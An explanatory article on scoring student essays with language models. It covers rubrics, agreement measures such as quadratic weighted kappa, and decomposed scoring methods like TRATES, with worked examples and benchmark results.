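# Grading essays from a language model's answers to rubric questions: interpretability and reliability

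## Rubrics, automated essay scoring and how agreement is measured

Automated essay scoring is the use of software to grade student writing. Testing organizations adopted it in the 1990s, and since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers and teachers have also tried large language models, which are programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and can follow written instructions. In direct scoring, the simplest method, the model receives the essay and the marking criteria and returns a grade. In decomposed scoring, the model answers several narrow questions about each essay, such as whether it states a position or how well its paragraphs connect. Software turns the answers into numbers, called features, and a formula computes the grade from them. A teacher can then see each answer and how much it counts toward the grade, which isn't possible when the model returns only a grade.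 Being able to inspect a grade this way doesn't establish that it is accurate, stable and fair. Nearly all research on those questions compares the machine with human graders.

### Rubrics and the people who apply them

Graders work from a rubric, the written criteria an essay must meet to earn each score. In an example from *TRATES* (Eltanbouly, Albatarni and Elsayed, 2025), an essay earns 2 for organization if its ideas follow a logical sequence, 1 if the connections between them are weak, and 0 if it has no evident organization. A holistic rubric produces one score for the whole essay, while an analytic rubric produces a separate score for each trait, or aspect of the writing, such as organization or grammar. Holistic scoring is quicker and cheaper, but analytic scores show students where their writing is weak. Analytic scoring is worth the extra time only if graders can judge each trait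 separately, without letting their overall impression of the essay influence every score (the halo effect).

Many testing programs use double scoring, in which two people grade each essay independently and the program then decides on one resolved score. Trained graders using the same rubric still disagree. Some are more severe than others, and some avoid the ends of the scale. Rubric words like "weak" are open to interpretation, and with a holistic rubric each grader must decide how far a good argument makes up for bad spelling. The same person may also grade differently on another day. How much graders disagree depends on the trait. In 1966 Ellis Page, an education researcher at the University of Connecticut, had eight English teachers score each of 256 essays on five traits. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, published the following year, reported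 that the teachers' pooled scores had a reliability of 0.85 for mechanics (1 would mean no grader error) but only 0.72 for creativity.

### From word counts to language models

Page wanted to imitate those judgements with a computer. His Project Essay Grade, begun in December 1964, distinguished "trins", the intrinsic qualities a human reader cares about, such as apt word choice, from "proxes", things a computer could count that tend to go along with them, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Clerks typed 272 high-school essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes in each. Average word length correlated with the teachers' overall judgements at 0.51, and essay length at 0.32. Multiple regression, which finds the weights that best predict a known outcome, combined all 30 proxes into a grade that correlated with the teachers' judgements at 0.71.

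Page then fitted the weights on 138 essays and graded 138 others. Correlations among the five judges (four teachers and the computer) ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the computer's did not stand out from the teachers'. This result reflects the teachers' modest agreement with one another as much as the program's performance. Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order, so shuffling an essay's sentences would have left most of the counts, and hence most of the grade, unchanged.

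Later systems used better proxes. The best documented is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization, has used since 1999. Its first version drew on more than 60 features and let a statistical procedure choose among them. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, objected that such procedures can give a feature a positive weight in one scoring model and a negative weight in another, which makes the scores hard to explain. Their second version has ten features:

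- rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style
- organization and development
- vocabulary level and average word length
- two measures of how closely an essay's words match those of graded essays on the same topic

The score is a weighted average of the ten, rescaled so that the scores have the same mean and spread as a human grader's. Experts can set the weights by hand. On more than 25,000 essays, one fixed set of weights agreed with human graders about as well as weights fitted separately to each writing task.

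Anyone can read such a formula and see how narrow its features are. The organization feature compares each essay to a five-paragraph template with an introduction, three supported main points, and a conclusion, so a well-organized essay with a different structure loses credit.

Neural networks learn their own representation of a text from raw words and human scores, so they do not need hand-built features. According to *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026), early neural scorers agreed with human graders better than feature-based ones did, especially on longer and more complex essays. But their scores are harder to interpret. A network such as BERT, a Google language model that researchers adapt to scoring by further training, represents an essay as hundreds of numbers with no assigned meaning, so a teacher cannot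 tell from them why an essay received a 3.

A general-purpose language model can score essays without training on graded ones and can give written reasons on request, but its agreement with human graders varies widely. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 on quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the field's usual measure, on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Most studies reported values above 0.30. Li and colleagues did not compute an average because some studies reported only their best result and others reported dozens. The models were mostly GPT-4 (32 studies) and GPT-3.5 (22 studies), so the synthesis is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

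Specially trained networks did better than direct scoring in at least one comparison from that period. In *DREsS*, Yoo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o in May and June 2024 on essays from English courses at a South Korean college. It reached a QWK of 0.304 with no examples and 0.428 with five, while BERT reached 0.685 after training on scored essays that included some from the same courses. Part of that gap comes from BERT's exposure to how those instructors grade. Decomposed scoring is meant to provide the same benefit in a form people can read. In TRATES, for example, a language model answers questions drawn from the rubric, and a regression learns from human scores how much each answer should count.

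### The public essay sets

A few public collections supply most of the evidence.

- **ASAP**, nearly 13,000 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10 on eight writing tasks, comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a 2012 contest that drew more than 250 teams according to Education Week (2012).
- **ASAP++** adds trait scores to the six ASAP tasks that had only an overall score; Mathias and Bhattacharyya, in *ASAP++*, published it in 2018.
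- **ASAP 2.0**, which Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality*, introduced to remedy faults in the original, has about 25,000 argumentative essays based on source texts, with consistent rubrics and demographic data on the writers.
- **ELLIPSE** has about 6,500 essays by English language learners in grades 8 to 12, and *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus* describes how two trained graders gave each essay an overall score and six trait scores.
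- **DREsS** combines 2,279 essays from the Korean classrooms and 6,515 from older collections, all scored for content, organization and language, with 40,185 synthetic essays that each have a score for only one of the three traits.
- **ASAP-SAS**, from a follow-up contest, covers short answers averaging about 50 words; a catalogue by a German research institute, Leibniz IPN's *Software & Data*, lists ten questions scored 0–2 or 0–3.

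The human scores in these sets vary in quality, which matters most for traits. A single annotator scored most of the ASAP++ essays. Where a trait score differed by two or more points from an original grader's overall score, a second annotator scored the essay too, and Mathias and Bhattacharyya kept the score closer to the overall one. They did this because trait and overall scores correlated at nearly 0.9 in the two tasks that already had both. But the rule pulls trait scores toward the overall score, so a machine that separated the traits more sharply than the annotators did would agree less with the recorded scores. In DREsS, one instructor graded each classroom essay, so nobody can measure agreement between instructors. Some of its older essays come from ASAP and ASAP++, so results on the three sets are not fully independent.

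### Quadratic weighted kappa

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of essays on which human and machine give the same score. It has two faults. A machine that gives every essay the most common score can reach a respectable percentage without reading anything, and a miss by one point counts as much as a miss by four. QWK corrects both. Let O(i, j) be the share of essays that received score i from the humans and score j from the machine. Let E(i, j) be the share one would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated, which is the proportion of human scores equal to i multiplied by the proportion of machine scores equal to j. Then, summing over all pairs of scores,

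QWK = 1 − [ Σ (i − j)² O(i, j) ] / [ Σ (i − j)² E(i, j) ]

The top of the fraction is the average squared gap between human and machine. The bottom is the average squared gap that chance would produce. Take ten essays on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
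| Squared gap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The squared gaps add up to 3, so their mean is 0.30. The humans gave scores of 0, 1 and 2 to 20%, 40% and 40% of the essays, and the machine gave them to 10%, 50% and 40%. A human score and a machine score drawn at random from these distributions would differ by one point half the time and by two points 12% of the time. The squared gap expected by chance is therefore 0.50 × 1 + 0.12 × 4 = 0.98, and QWK is 1 − 0.30/0.98, or about 0.69. By a convention that Li and colleagues cite, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as good agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and anything below 0.20 as poor.

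A little algebra turns the formula into a more revealing one:

QWK = 2 × covariance / (variance of human scores + variance of machine scores + squared difference of the means)

The covariance reflects how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The last term in the denominator penalizes scores that are too harsh or too generous on average, which correlation does not. Suppose the humans score ten essays 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the machine gives every essay exactly one point less. The machine ranks the essays as the humans do, and the correlation is 1. But the mean squared gap is also 1 and the gap expected by chance is 2.12, so QWK is only 0.53. A constant shift of two points, on a longer scale, would lower QWK to 0.22. In both cases, adding a constant to every machine score would restore perfect agreement.

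Real models come close to this case. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, had Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, score traits of ASAP essays from 0 to 10. Almost all its scores fell between 2 and 4. Averaged and mapped straight onto the official scales, they gave a QWK of 0.204. Stretching the averages to fill the whole range before mapping them raised the QWK to 0.388 from the same answers. The lower figure therefore understates how well the model told better essays from worse ones, though 0.388 is still only fair agreement.

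QWK also depends on which essays are in the sample. If a scorer ranks the essays perfectly but shifts every score by one point, QWK is 0.53 when the variance of the human scores is 0.56, as above, and 0.80 when the variance is 2. Albatarni and Elsayed showed in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (2026) that the number of essays, an uneven spread of scores and the length of the scale can all make QWK unstable or misleading. It is therefore safer to compare two scorers on the same essays than to compare QWK figures from different sets of essays.

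A machine's agreement with a human grader is naturally compared with how well two human graders agree. On the 1,199 ASAP essays that Nguyen and colleagues sampled, the two human graders reached an average QWK of 0.769, ranging from 0.69 to 0.85 across the eight writing tasks. A machine could agree with a human grader better than a second human does, because the second human also makes errors. If two equally reliable graders with independent errors correlate at 0.77, an error-free machine would correlate with either of them at the square root of 0.77, about 0.88. Attali and Burstein argued that no machine can exceed the agreement between two humans, but in their own data, e-rater matched the second human grader at least as well as the first grader did in nearly every testing program.

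### Consistency, bias and validity

High agreement with human graders can hide quite different faults, and it helps to keep three properties apart.

A scorer is consistent if it gives the same essay the same score each time. Counting rules like those in e-rater are automatically consistent, but a language model may not be, because its answers can change between runs and its developer can replace it with a new version.

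Bias is systematic error in one direction. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, measure it as the average of machine score minus human score, so a negative number means the machine scored more harshly. In their test on ASAP 2.0, with instructions that gave only the 1-to-6 scale, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored essays an average of 1.47 points below the human scores. Bias can also affect a single trait or one group of writers even when the overall average is close to zero. The human scores may themselves be biased. Yoo and colleagues attribute the scarcity of low scores in their classroom essays to instructors' reluctance to discourage students.

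Validity means that a score supports the use people make of it, such as placing a student in a course or telling them what to revise. It depends on whether the score reflects the construct, the skill the test is meant to measure. Grading by word count alone shows why validity is separate from consistency and agreement. Recounting the words in an essay always gives the same result, and rescaling can remove the average error. On the ASAP sample, length alone, stretched to fill each scale, reached a QWK of 0.523, higher than any of the four small language models that Nguyen and colleagues tested. But a student could raise the grade by padding the essay.

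Attali and Burstein therefore wanted evidence beyond agreement on single essays. They measured how well the score on one essay predicted the score on another for almost 2,000 students who had each written two. The correlation was 0.59 for e-rater and 0.58 for the average of two human graders, which suggests that e-rater measured something stable about the writers. That stable trait may not be relevant, since a habit of writing at length would also carry over from one essay to the next. Checking its relevance requires examining what goes into the score.

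## From rubric to questions to grade: how the method works

Decomposed scoring systems differ in who writes the questions, which answers the model may give, and whether the weights in the formula come from human scores. TRATES is a good main example because Eltanbouly and colleagues published the instructions they gave the model at each step.

### TRATES step by step

TRATES scores one trait at a time. First, the language model receives the trait's rubric and an instruction to turn it into assessment questions. It writes these questions once per rubric, before it receives any essays. Each question must be short, begin with "How would you rate", cover a single criterion and allow the answers high, medium or low. Eltanbouly and colleagues tried three open models, Starling-LM-7B-beta, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all small enough to run on one graphics card. From one organization rubric, Starling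 produced a question about how smooth and effective the transitions are among sentences, paragraphs and ideas.

Next, the same model receives an essay, the writing task, the student's grade level and one of the questions, and replies with one word, "high", "medium" or "low". Each question goes in a separate call, so the prompt doesn't include its other answers. Software then converts the replies to 3, 2 and 1.

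The last step is a regression that predicts the trait score. With Starling, it takes in about 18 answers per trait on average, along with 85 other features:

- 16 measures of length, such as the number of words and the average sentence length
- 12 measures of readability, including a count of spelling errors
- 43 measures of word types and punctuation, such as the proportion of commas
- 5 measures of sentence complexity and 5 of emotional tone
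- 4 facts about the writing task: the type of essay, its expected length, the length of any source text and the students' grade level

The extra features make the predictions more accurate, but they also make a TRATES score depend on more than the rubric. One of these features is word count, which a student can raise by padding.

Eltanbouly and colleagues describe the regression as simple, and it is small, but it isn't a plain weighted sum. It is a neural network with one to three layers of 16 or 32 units each. With one layer and the default settings, it computes

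predicted score = b + Σₖ vₖ · max(0, aₖ + Σⱼ uₖⱼ xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the value of feature j, and a, b, u and v are numbers fitted to human scores. Each unit k computes its own weighted sum of all the features and passes it on only if it is positive. An answer therefore has no single weight, and moving "transitions" from medium to high can add more to one essay's score than to another's, depending on their other features.

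TRATES is meant for writing tasks that have no graded essays yet. In the main experiment, the regression scored essays from one ASAP task after being trained on human scores from the others. The tasks have different rubrics, so the language model answers questions from several of them. Starling's 25 organization questions, for example, come from three rubrics. The tasks also differ in grade level. A top score in grade 7 may reflect weaker writing than a top score in grade 10, so during training the highest possible score was 4 for grade 7, 5 for grade 8 and 6 for grade 10. Eltanbouly and colleagues chose these limits by judgement after reading the rubrics.

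### Two essays graded by hand

A plain weighted sum is easier to follow than a network, so this example uses one. The organization rubric from the previous section gives 2 for ideas in a logical sequence, 1 for weak connections and 0 for no evident organization. The table shows four sub-questions for this rubric in the style of TRATES, with answers for two essays. The questions, answers and weights are illustrative.

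| How would you rate... | Weight | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the logical order of the ideas? | 0.4 | high (3) | medium (2) |
| the connections between one idea and the next? | 0.3 | medium (2) | low (1) |
| the clarity of the overall structure? | 0.2 | high (3) | medium (2) |
| the amount of material that is out of place? | −0.1 | low (1) | medium (2) |

The formula adds a constant of −0.6, so that the best possible answers give exactly 2 and the worst give 0:

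- Essay A: −0.6 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, which rounds to 2
- Essay B: −0.6 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, which rounds to 1

Essay B is 1.3 points below a perfect result, and 0.6 of that comes from the connections between ideas, so the student knows where to start revising. A single different answer can also change a grade. If the model had rated the connections in Essay A low instead of medium, the essay's total would have been 1.4 and its grade 1.

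The last question has a negative weight because a high answer indicates a weaker essay. Starling wrote a similar question for word choice, asking whether the language ever seems overdone or forced. A regression fitted to human scores can count such an answer against the essay, but a plain average counts every high answer in its favor. Averaging the four answers unchanged gives 2.25 for Essay A and 1.75 for Essay B. Subtracting 1 to match the rubric's scale leaves 1.25 and 0.75, so both essays get a 1. Reversing the last answer first, so that low counts as 3, gives 1.75 and 0.75, and the grades are again 2 and 1.

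### Grading without human scores to learn from

A teacher who has no graded essays can still set the weights by hand. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe open-source software that does this for any rubric. In the usual case, where at least one criterion earns credit, it computes

grade = Σ wᵢvᵢ / (sum of the positive weights), limited to between 0 and 1

where vᵢ is the value of answer i, from 0 to 1, and a negative weight marks a fault that costs points. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and −1, and with high, medium and low worth 1, 0.5 and 0, Essay A gets 7.5/9 = 0.83 and Essay B gets 2.5/9 = 0.28. On the scale from 0 to 2, those again round to 2 and 1. Hand-set weights are easy to defend to a student, but they don't correct for a model that is harsher than the teacher.

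Lee, Cai and colleagues (2024) addressed that problem in *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring* with a method called Multi-Trait Specialization. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) first condenses the human graders' guidelines into four traits and writes criteria for scoring each from 0 to 10. The scoring model then has four separate conversations about each essay, one per trait. In each conversation, it first quotes relevant passages and comments on them, then gives a score in its second reply. The method scores whole traits, so it divides the rubric less finely than TRATES does.

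The four scores count equally. Let m be their average for an essay, and let Q1 and Q3 be the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of these averages across all the essays. Then

c = m, limited to between Q1 − 1.5(Q3 − Q1) and Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1)

grade = a + (b − a) × (c − lowest c) / (highest c − lowest c)

where a and b are the bottom and top of the official scale. The second line is min-max rescaling, which stretches the results to fill the scale. The first keeps one freakish essay from squeezing all the others together.

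Rescaling made a large difference for models that bunch their scores. With Llama-2-7B on ASAP essays, mapping the 0-to-10 averages directly onto the official scale gave a QWK of 0.254. Min-max rescaling raised it to 0.477, and also limiting outliers raised it to 0.484. Limiting outliers mattered more for Llama-2-13B on TOEFL11, a set of English proficiency test essays. There, QWK was 0.445 with the direct mapping, 0.420 with rescaling alone and 0.567 with both steps.

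However, an essay's grade then depends on the other essays in the batch. On a scale from 0 to 2, an essay with an average of 6 gets a 1 if the averages in the batch run from 5 to 7, and a 2 if they run from 3 to 6. Somebody always gets the lowest grade, even if the whole class writes well, and a single essay can't be graded at all. A teacher could avoid this by using the lowest and highest averages from an earlier batch, as long as the new essays are similar.

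### Who writes the questions

Having a language model write the questions takes little work, but different models produce quite different sets from the same rubrics. For ASAP, Gemma wrote an average of 8.6 questions per trait, Starling 18.5 and Llama 20.3. The rubric's length also affects the number of questions. Starling wrote only 4 to 10 per trait from the ELLIPSE rubrics, which are shorter than the ASAP ones. People still have to check whether the questions are good.

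Experts can write the questions instead, but this can take a lot of work. In their survey of rubrics for language models, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) cite a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Essay scoring needs far less work because one set of questions can serve every essay that shares a rubric. A sensible compromise, also covered in the survey, is to have a model draft the criteria and an expert revise them once.

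The questions can also come from student work. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) describes AnalyticScore, a scorer for short answers. A language model reads a set of student answers and extracts up to 15 statements from them. For a question about how pandas and koalas resemble each other and differ from pythons, one statement might be that pandas eat mostly bamboo. The model then labels each student's answer 2 if it directly paraphrases the statement, 1 if it does so partly and 0 if it doesn't. This can capture ideas that the rubric's writers did not foresee. But the statements don't indicate what deserves credit, so the human scores used to fit the weights alone determine how much each one counts. The approach suits short answers, where many students make the same points, better than essays on an open topic.

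### Yes or no, three levels, or a number

Yes/no questions are the simplest to answer and check, but they discard differences of degree. Suppose the model answers yes whenever it would otherwise have said medium or high. Essays A and B then differ on only two of the four questions instead of all four, so a formula has less information for telling them apart. Adding more yes/no questions can make up for this, but it requires more calls to the model.

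Finer scales are harder to apply consistently. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Deng and colleagues in which agreement with human ratings fell as criteria moved from yes/no to finer scales. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern when they tested Google's Gemini-3-Flash in early 2026 on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. The model matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion. On four graded criteria, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. A yes/no question leaves fewer ways to be wrong, and because the test included only one yes/no criterion, it can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the subject. The results do suggest that near misses on graded questions are common even for a 2026 model.

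Numeric scales such as 0 to 10 look more precise than they are, because models tend to use only part of the range. Eltanbouly and colleagues avoided numbers because a model may treat a higher number as a sign of a better essay, even when the question is about a fault.

Some essays don't contain enough to answer every rubric question. Autorubric lets the model mark a criterion as impossible to assess, and the user chooses how to handle it. Skipping the criterion gives the remaining ones more weight, while counting it as zero penalizes the student. These two choices could produce very different grades for an essay too short to show any paragraph structure.

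### Separate calls, quoted evidence and running time

Asking all the questions in one call takes less compute because the model processes the essay only once, but its answer to one question can then influence the next. Lee and colleagues used Llama-2-13B to score ASAP essays on four traits. Scoring all four in one reply gave a QWK of 0.306, and scoring each in a separate conversation gave 0.492. The gain is large, but it comes from one run of a model released in 2023, and newer models may handle long lists of questions better.

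Splitting a rubric into separate questions can also make grading worse. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a single overall judgement with a detailed rubric did better than separate judgements on tasks where completeness mattered. A model that checks one point at a time may not detect that something is missing. For example, an essay can have a clear thesis, smooth transitions and correct grammar but fail to answer the essay question, and the model may miss this unless one of the sub-questions covers it.

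TRATES asks each question in a separate call, so grading time grows with the number of questions. On one Nvidia A10 graphics card, Starling took 2.0 seconds to answer 9 questions about the word choice of an average essay of about 350 words, and 7.0 seconds to answer 31 questions about its content. That is about 0.23 seconds per question, or roughly half as much for essays of about 100 words. The length, readability and other features took 0.14 seconds and the regression about a tenth of a millisecond, bringing the total to between 2.1 and 7.1 seconds per essay for each trait. Scoring all five traits of the first ASAP task takes 93 questions and about 21 seconds per essay, so its 1,783 essays would take about ten and a half hours on one card. This is acceptable for overnight grading, and more cards would shorten it because the calls don't depend on one another.

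Asking the model to quote evidence first takes more computation because it has to write sentences instead of one word. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, adding the quotations raised QWK from 0.492 to 0.560. Part of the gain may come from giving the model a second turn and more room to write, regardless of what it writes. With the 7-billion-parameter models, grading the test sample of about 1,300 ASAP essays took roughly a day on an Nvidia A40 card, or more than a minute per essay.

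*AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, makes the evidence more structured by having the model first fill in a template, written by hand for each rubric. For a science question about testing plastics, the template records whether the student reached a valid conclusion, quotes each suggested improvement and counts them. A second call to the model then assigns the score, using the template, the rubric and the original answer. This falls short of decomposed scoring because no formula connects the template to the score, so the model can record two improvements and still give a score that doesn't fit them.

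The results were mixed. The template raised GPT-4o's QWK from 0.540 to 0.629 on short answers about a reading passage, a task with a four-component rubric. It lowered Llama-3.1-70B's QWK from 0.704 to 0.660 on a biology question scored mostly by counting key elements. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors in filling in the template can outweigh its benefits when the task is simple. Every model they timed took longer per answer with the template.

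AnalyticScore makes extra calls because it asks the model to label each statement repeatedly until one label has come up three times. This takes three to seven calls per statement, so a short answer checked against 15 statements needs 45 to 105 calls. To reduce the cost, Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to label a sample of 10,000 pairs of answers and statements, then trained the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce its labels.

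### Fitting the weights to human scores

When graded essays are available, the obvious approach is to choose the weights whose predictions come closest to the human scores. But answers to related sub-questions tend to rise and fall together, which makes the weights unstable. Suppose two questions always get the same answer. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4 then give exactly the same grades as weights of 1.0 and −0.2, and the second pair would tell a student that better transitions lower the grade. Ridge regression avoids this by penalizing large weights. It finds the values of b and w that minimize

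Σ (human score − b − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where the first sum runs over the essays and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The squares of 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.32 and those of 1.0 and −0.2 to 1.04, so ridge regression prefers the first pair. A larger λ makes the weights steadier but pulls them all toward zero, so the predictions spread out less. Ridge was among the best methods for predicting rubric scores from linguistic features in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), and in most cases the best formulas needed only some of the available features.

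Ridge regression still assumes that each step on the scale is the same size. Graders may find it much harder to earn a 2 than a 1. Ordinal logistic regression, which AnalyticScore uses, drops the assumption by learning where one grade ends and the next begins:

η = Σᵢ w(i, answer to i)

grade = j if θⱼ ≤ η < θⱼ₊₁

Each possible answer to question i has its own weight, so the step from low to medium can be worth more than the step from medium to high. The weights of an essay's answers add up to a total, η, which measures the evidence for a high grade, and the thresholds θ divide the range of totals into grades. In training, an essay adds to the error if its total falls beyond a threshold bounding its human score or too close to one.

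In the worked example, leaving out the constant gives totals of 2.3 for Essay A and 1.3 for Essay B, and ordinary rounding puts the thresholds at 1.1 and 2.1. If the human graders rarely gave a 2, the regression might move the upper threshold to 2.4, and Essay A would get a 1 instead of a 2. The extra flexibility requires more graded essays, since four questions with three answers each have twelve weights to fit instead of four. This regression also reproduces the human graders' habits, as ridge regression does.

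### Using the model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply before producing one, and the answer "medium" doesn't show how likely the other answers were. Suppose the model gives "low", "medium" and "high" probabilities of 5%, 50% and 45% for one essay, and 45%, 50% and 5% for another. Both essays get a "medium", but if the three answers count as 1, 2 and 3, their averages are 2.4 and 1.6. A scorer can use the probabilities only if the model's developer makes them available.

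Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, kept the probabilities and used them to predict how individual people would judge a text. They tested the idea on conversations between users and an AI help system, not on essays. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each conversation, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Eight covered qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the choice of citations, and the ninth asked how satisfied the user would be overall. A small neural network then turned the probabilities for all nine questions, x, into a prediction for a particular judge a:

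z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁])

probabilities of judge a's answers to question i = softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ)[1; z₂])

The weights W and V are the same for every judge, while those marked with *a* are specific to one judge and capture that person's severity and priorities. The 1 in each bracket adds a constant term, and σ is a fixed curve that lets the network go beyond weighted sums. Softmax turns the results into a probability for each possible rating. The predicted rating is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by these probabilities.

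Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 judges gave to 250 artificial conversations. They then tested it on 223 real conversations, which 13 of the same judges had held and rated. GPT-3.5's own answer to the satisfaction question had a typical error of 0.90 points and a correlation of 0.14 with the judges' ratings. Always predicting the average rating from the training data gave a smaller error, 0.82. The full method reduced the error to 0.42 and raised the correlation to 0.35. Without the weights for individual judges, the error was 0.60 and the correlation was 0.20, so much of the benefit came from those weights.

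The size of the improvement is unclear. On the artificial conversations, the error fell from 0.82 to 0.40, which would mean that the network explained about three-quarters of the variation in the ratings. But its correlation with the ratings was also 0.40, and predictions with that correlation can explain only about 16% of the variation. Both figures suggest an improvement, but they are inconsistent if they cover the same ratings.

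Weights for individual graders would be useful to a teacher who wants a first draft of their own essay marks. But in a testing program, a student's grade shouldn't depend on who reads the essay. The program could average the predictions for all its graders, though it would still need a good number of past scores from each.

Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether the questions or the model's answers limited the method. When the network received the judges' own answers to the other eight questions instead of the model's, its predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the judges' overall ratings. With both sets of answers, the correlation was 0.72. The questions therefore covered much of what the judges cared about, and GPT-3.5's answers were the weaker part. Some of the advantage of using the judges' answers may come from a halo effect, since a judge who enjoyed a conversation may have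 rated everything about it more highly.

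## Benchmark experiments: does answering sub-questions predict human scores better than direct scoring?

In most published comparisons, a formula that combines a language model's answers to several sub-questions agrees with human graders better than the same model's direct score does. But researchers usually fit the formula to human scores, or stretch its results to fill the grading scale, and leave the direct score unadjusted. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from this calibration to the human graders' scale rather than from the sub-questions.

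### TRATES on two essay sets

Eltanbouly and colleagues compared three ways of using each of their small models to score eight traits in ASAP and ASAP++. In direct scoring, the model received the writing task, the trait's rubric and the essay, and replied with one number. The other two methods used the TRATES regression, which they trained on human scores from the other writing tasks. Its inputs were the model's answers to the rubric questions, either alone or with the length, readability and other conventional features. The table gives QWK averaged over the eight traits.

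| Model | Direct scoring | Question answers only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-LM-7B-beta | 0.270 | 0.405 | 0.595 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.332 | 0.350 | 0.566 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.344 | 0.472 | 0.586 |

The question answers predicted human scores better than direct scoring did in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and trait. Three of the four exceptions involved Llama. On the language trait, its direct scores reached 0.484, while the regression on its answers reached only 0.316. Eltanbouly and colleagues suspect that some of Llama's questions fit the rubrics badly and added noise. Llama wrote the most questions, but Starling wrote nearly as many and improved the most over direct scoring, so the number of questions can't fully explain Llama's results.

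With all features, Starling and Gemma scored slightly above the best earlier result, 0.575, and Llama scored slightly below it. That result came from ProTACT, a 2023 neural network that also learned from human scores on other writing tasks. TRATES has the best result on all eight traits only if one picks the best language model for each trait. With Starling alone, TRATES clearly beat ProTACT on some traits, such as content (0.636 against 0.596), but tied with it on organization and was slightly behind on word choice.

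To find out which features mattered, Eltanbouly and colleagues retrained Starling's regression several times, leaving out one group of features each time.

| Features left out | Average fall in QWK |
|---|---|
| Answers to the rubric questions | 0.076 |
| Facts about the writing task | 0.031 |
| Length | 0.023 |
| Sentence complexity | 0.018 |
| Readability | 0.017 |
| Word types and punctuation | 0.017 |
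| Emotional tone | 0.012 |

The questions mattered most overall, but much more for language than for organization. Removing them lowered performance by 0.133 on language and only 0.022 on organization, where word types and punctuation (0.073), facts about the writing task, and length all mattered more. A student who took the organization answers as the reason for the grade would be partly wrong. The table also understates the role of length. Several features in other groups, such as the numbers of different words and conjunctions, increase with essay length, so the regression could still estimate length without the direct measures.

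The experiment in the table's first row is a fairer test of the questions than the comparison with direct scoring, because the regression was trained on the same human scores with and without the answers. Adding the answers raised average QWK from about 0.52 to 0.595, a useful gain but much smaller than the gain over Starling's direct scoring, which had a QWK of 0.270.

The results on ELLIPSE, the essays by English language learners, are similar. Eltanbouly and colleagues used only Starling here and held out four of the 44 writing tasks at a time. Direct scoring averaged 0.24 over six traits, question answers alone 0.39, and all features 0.53. A regression on the conventional features alone reached 0.46, so the answers again added about 0.07. Grammar was the only trait on which the answers alone (0.45) did better than the conventional features alone (0.40), though there were an average of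 only seven answers per trait, compared with 89 conventional features.

ELLIPSE is a hard test because agreement among its human graders was below 0.6. Results varied widely around the 0.53 figure, from 0.25 on one writing task to 0.87 on another. Tasks average only about 147 essays each, so chance probably explains some of this spread.

### AnalyticScore on short answers

Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments*, tested AnalyticScore on the ten exam questions in ASAP-SAS. Its features come from student answers, not from the rubric, so the results are only indirect evidence about rubric questions. The experiment does, however, test whether many narrow judgements can be combined into an accurate score.

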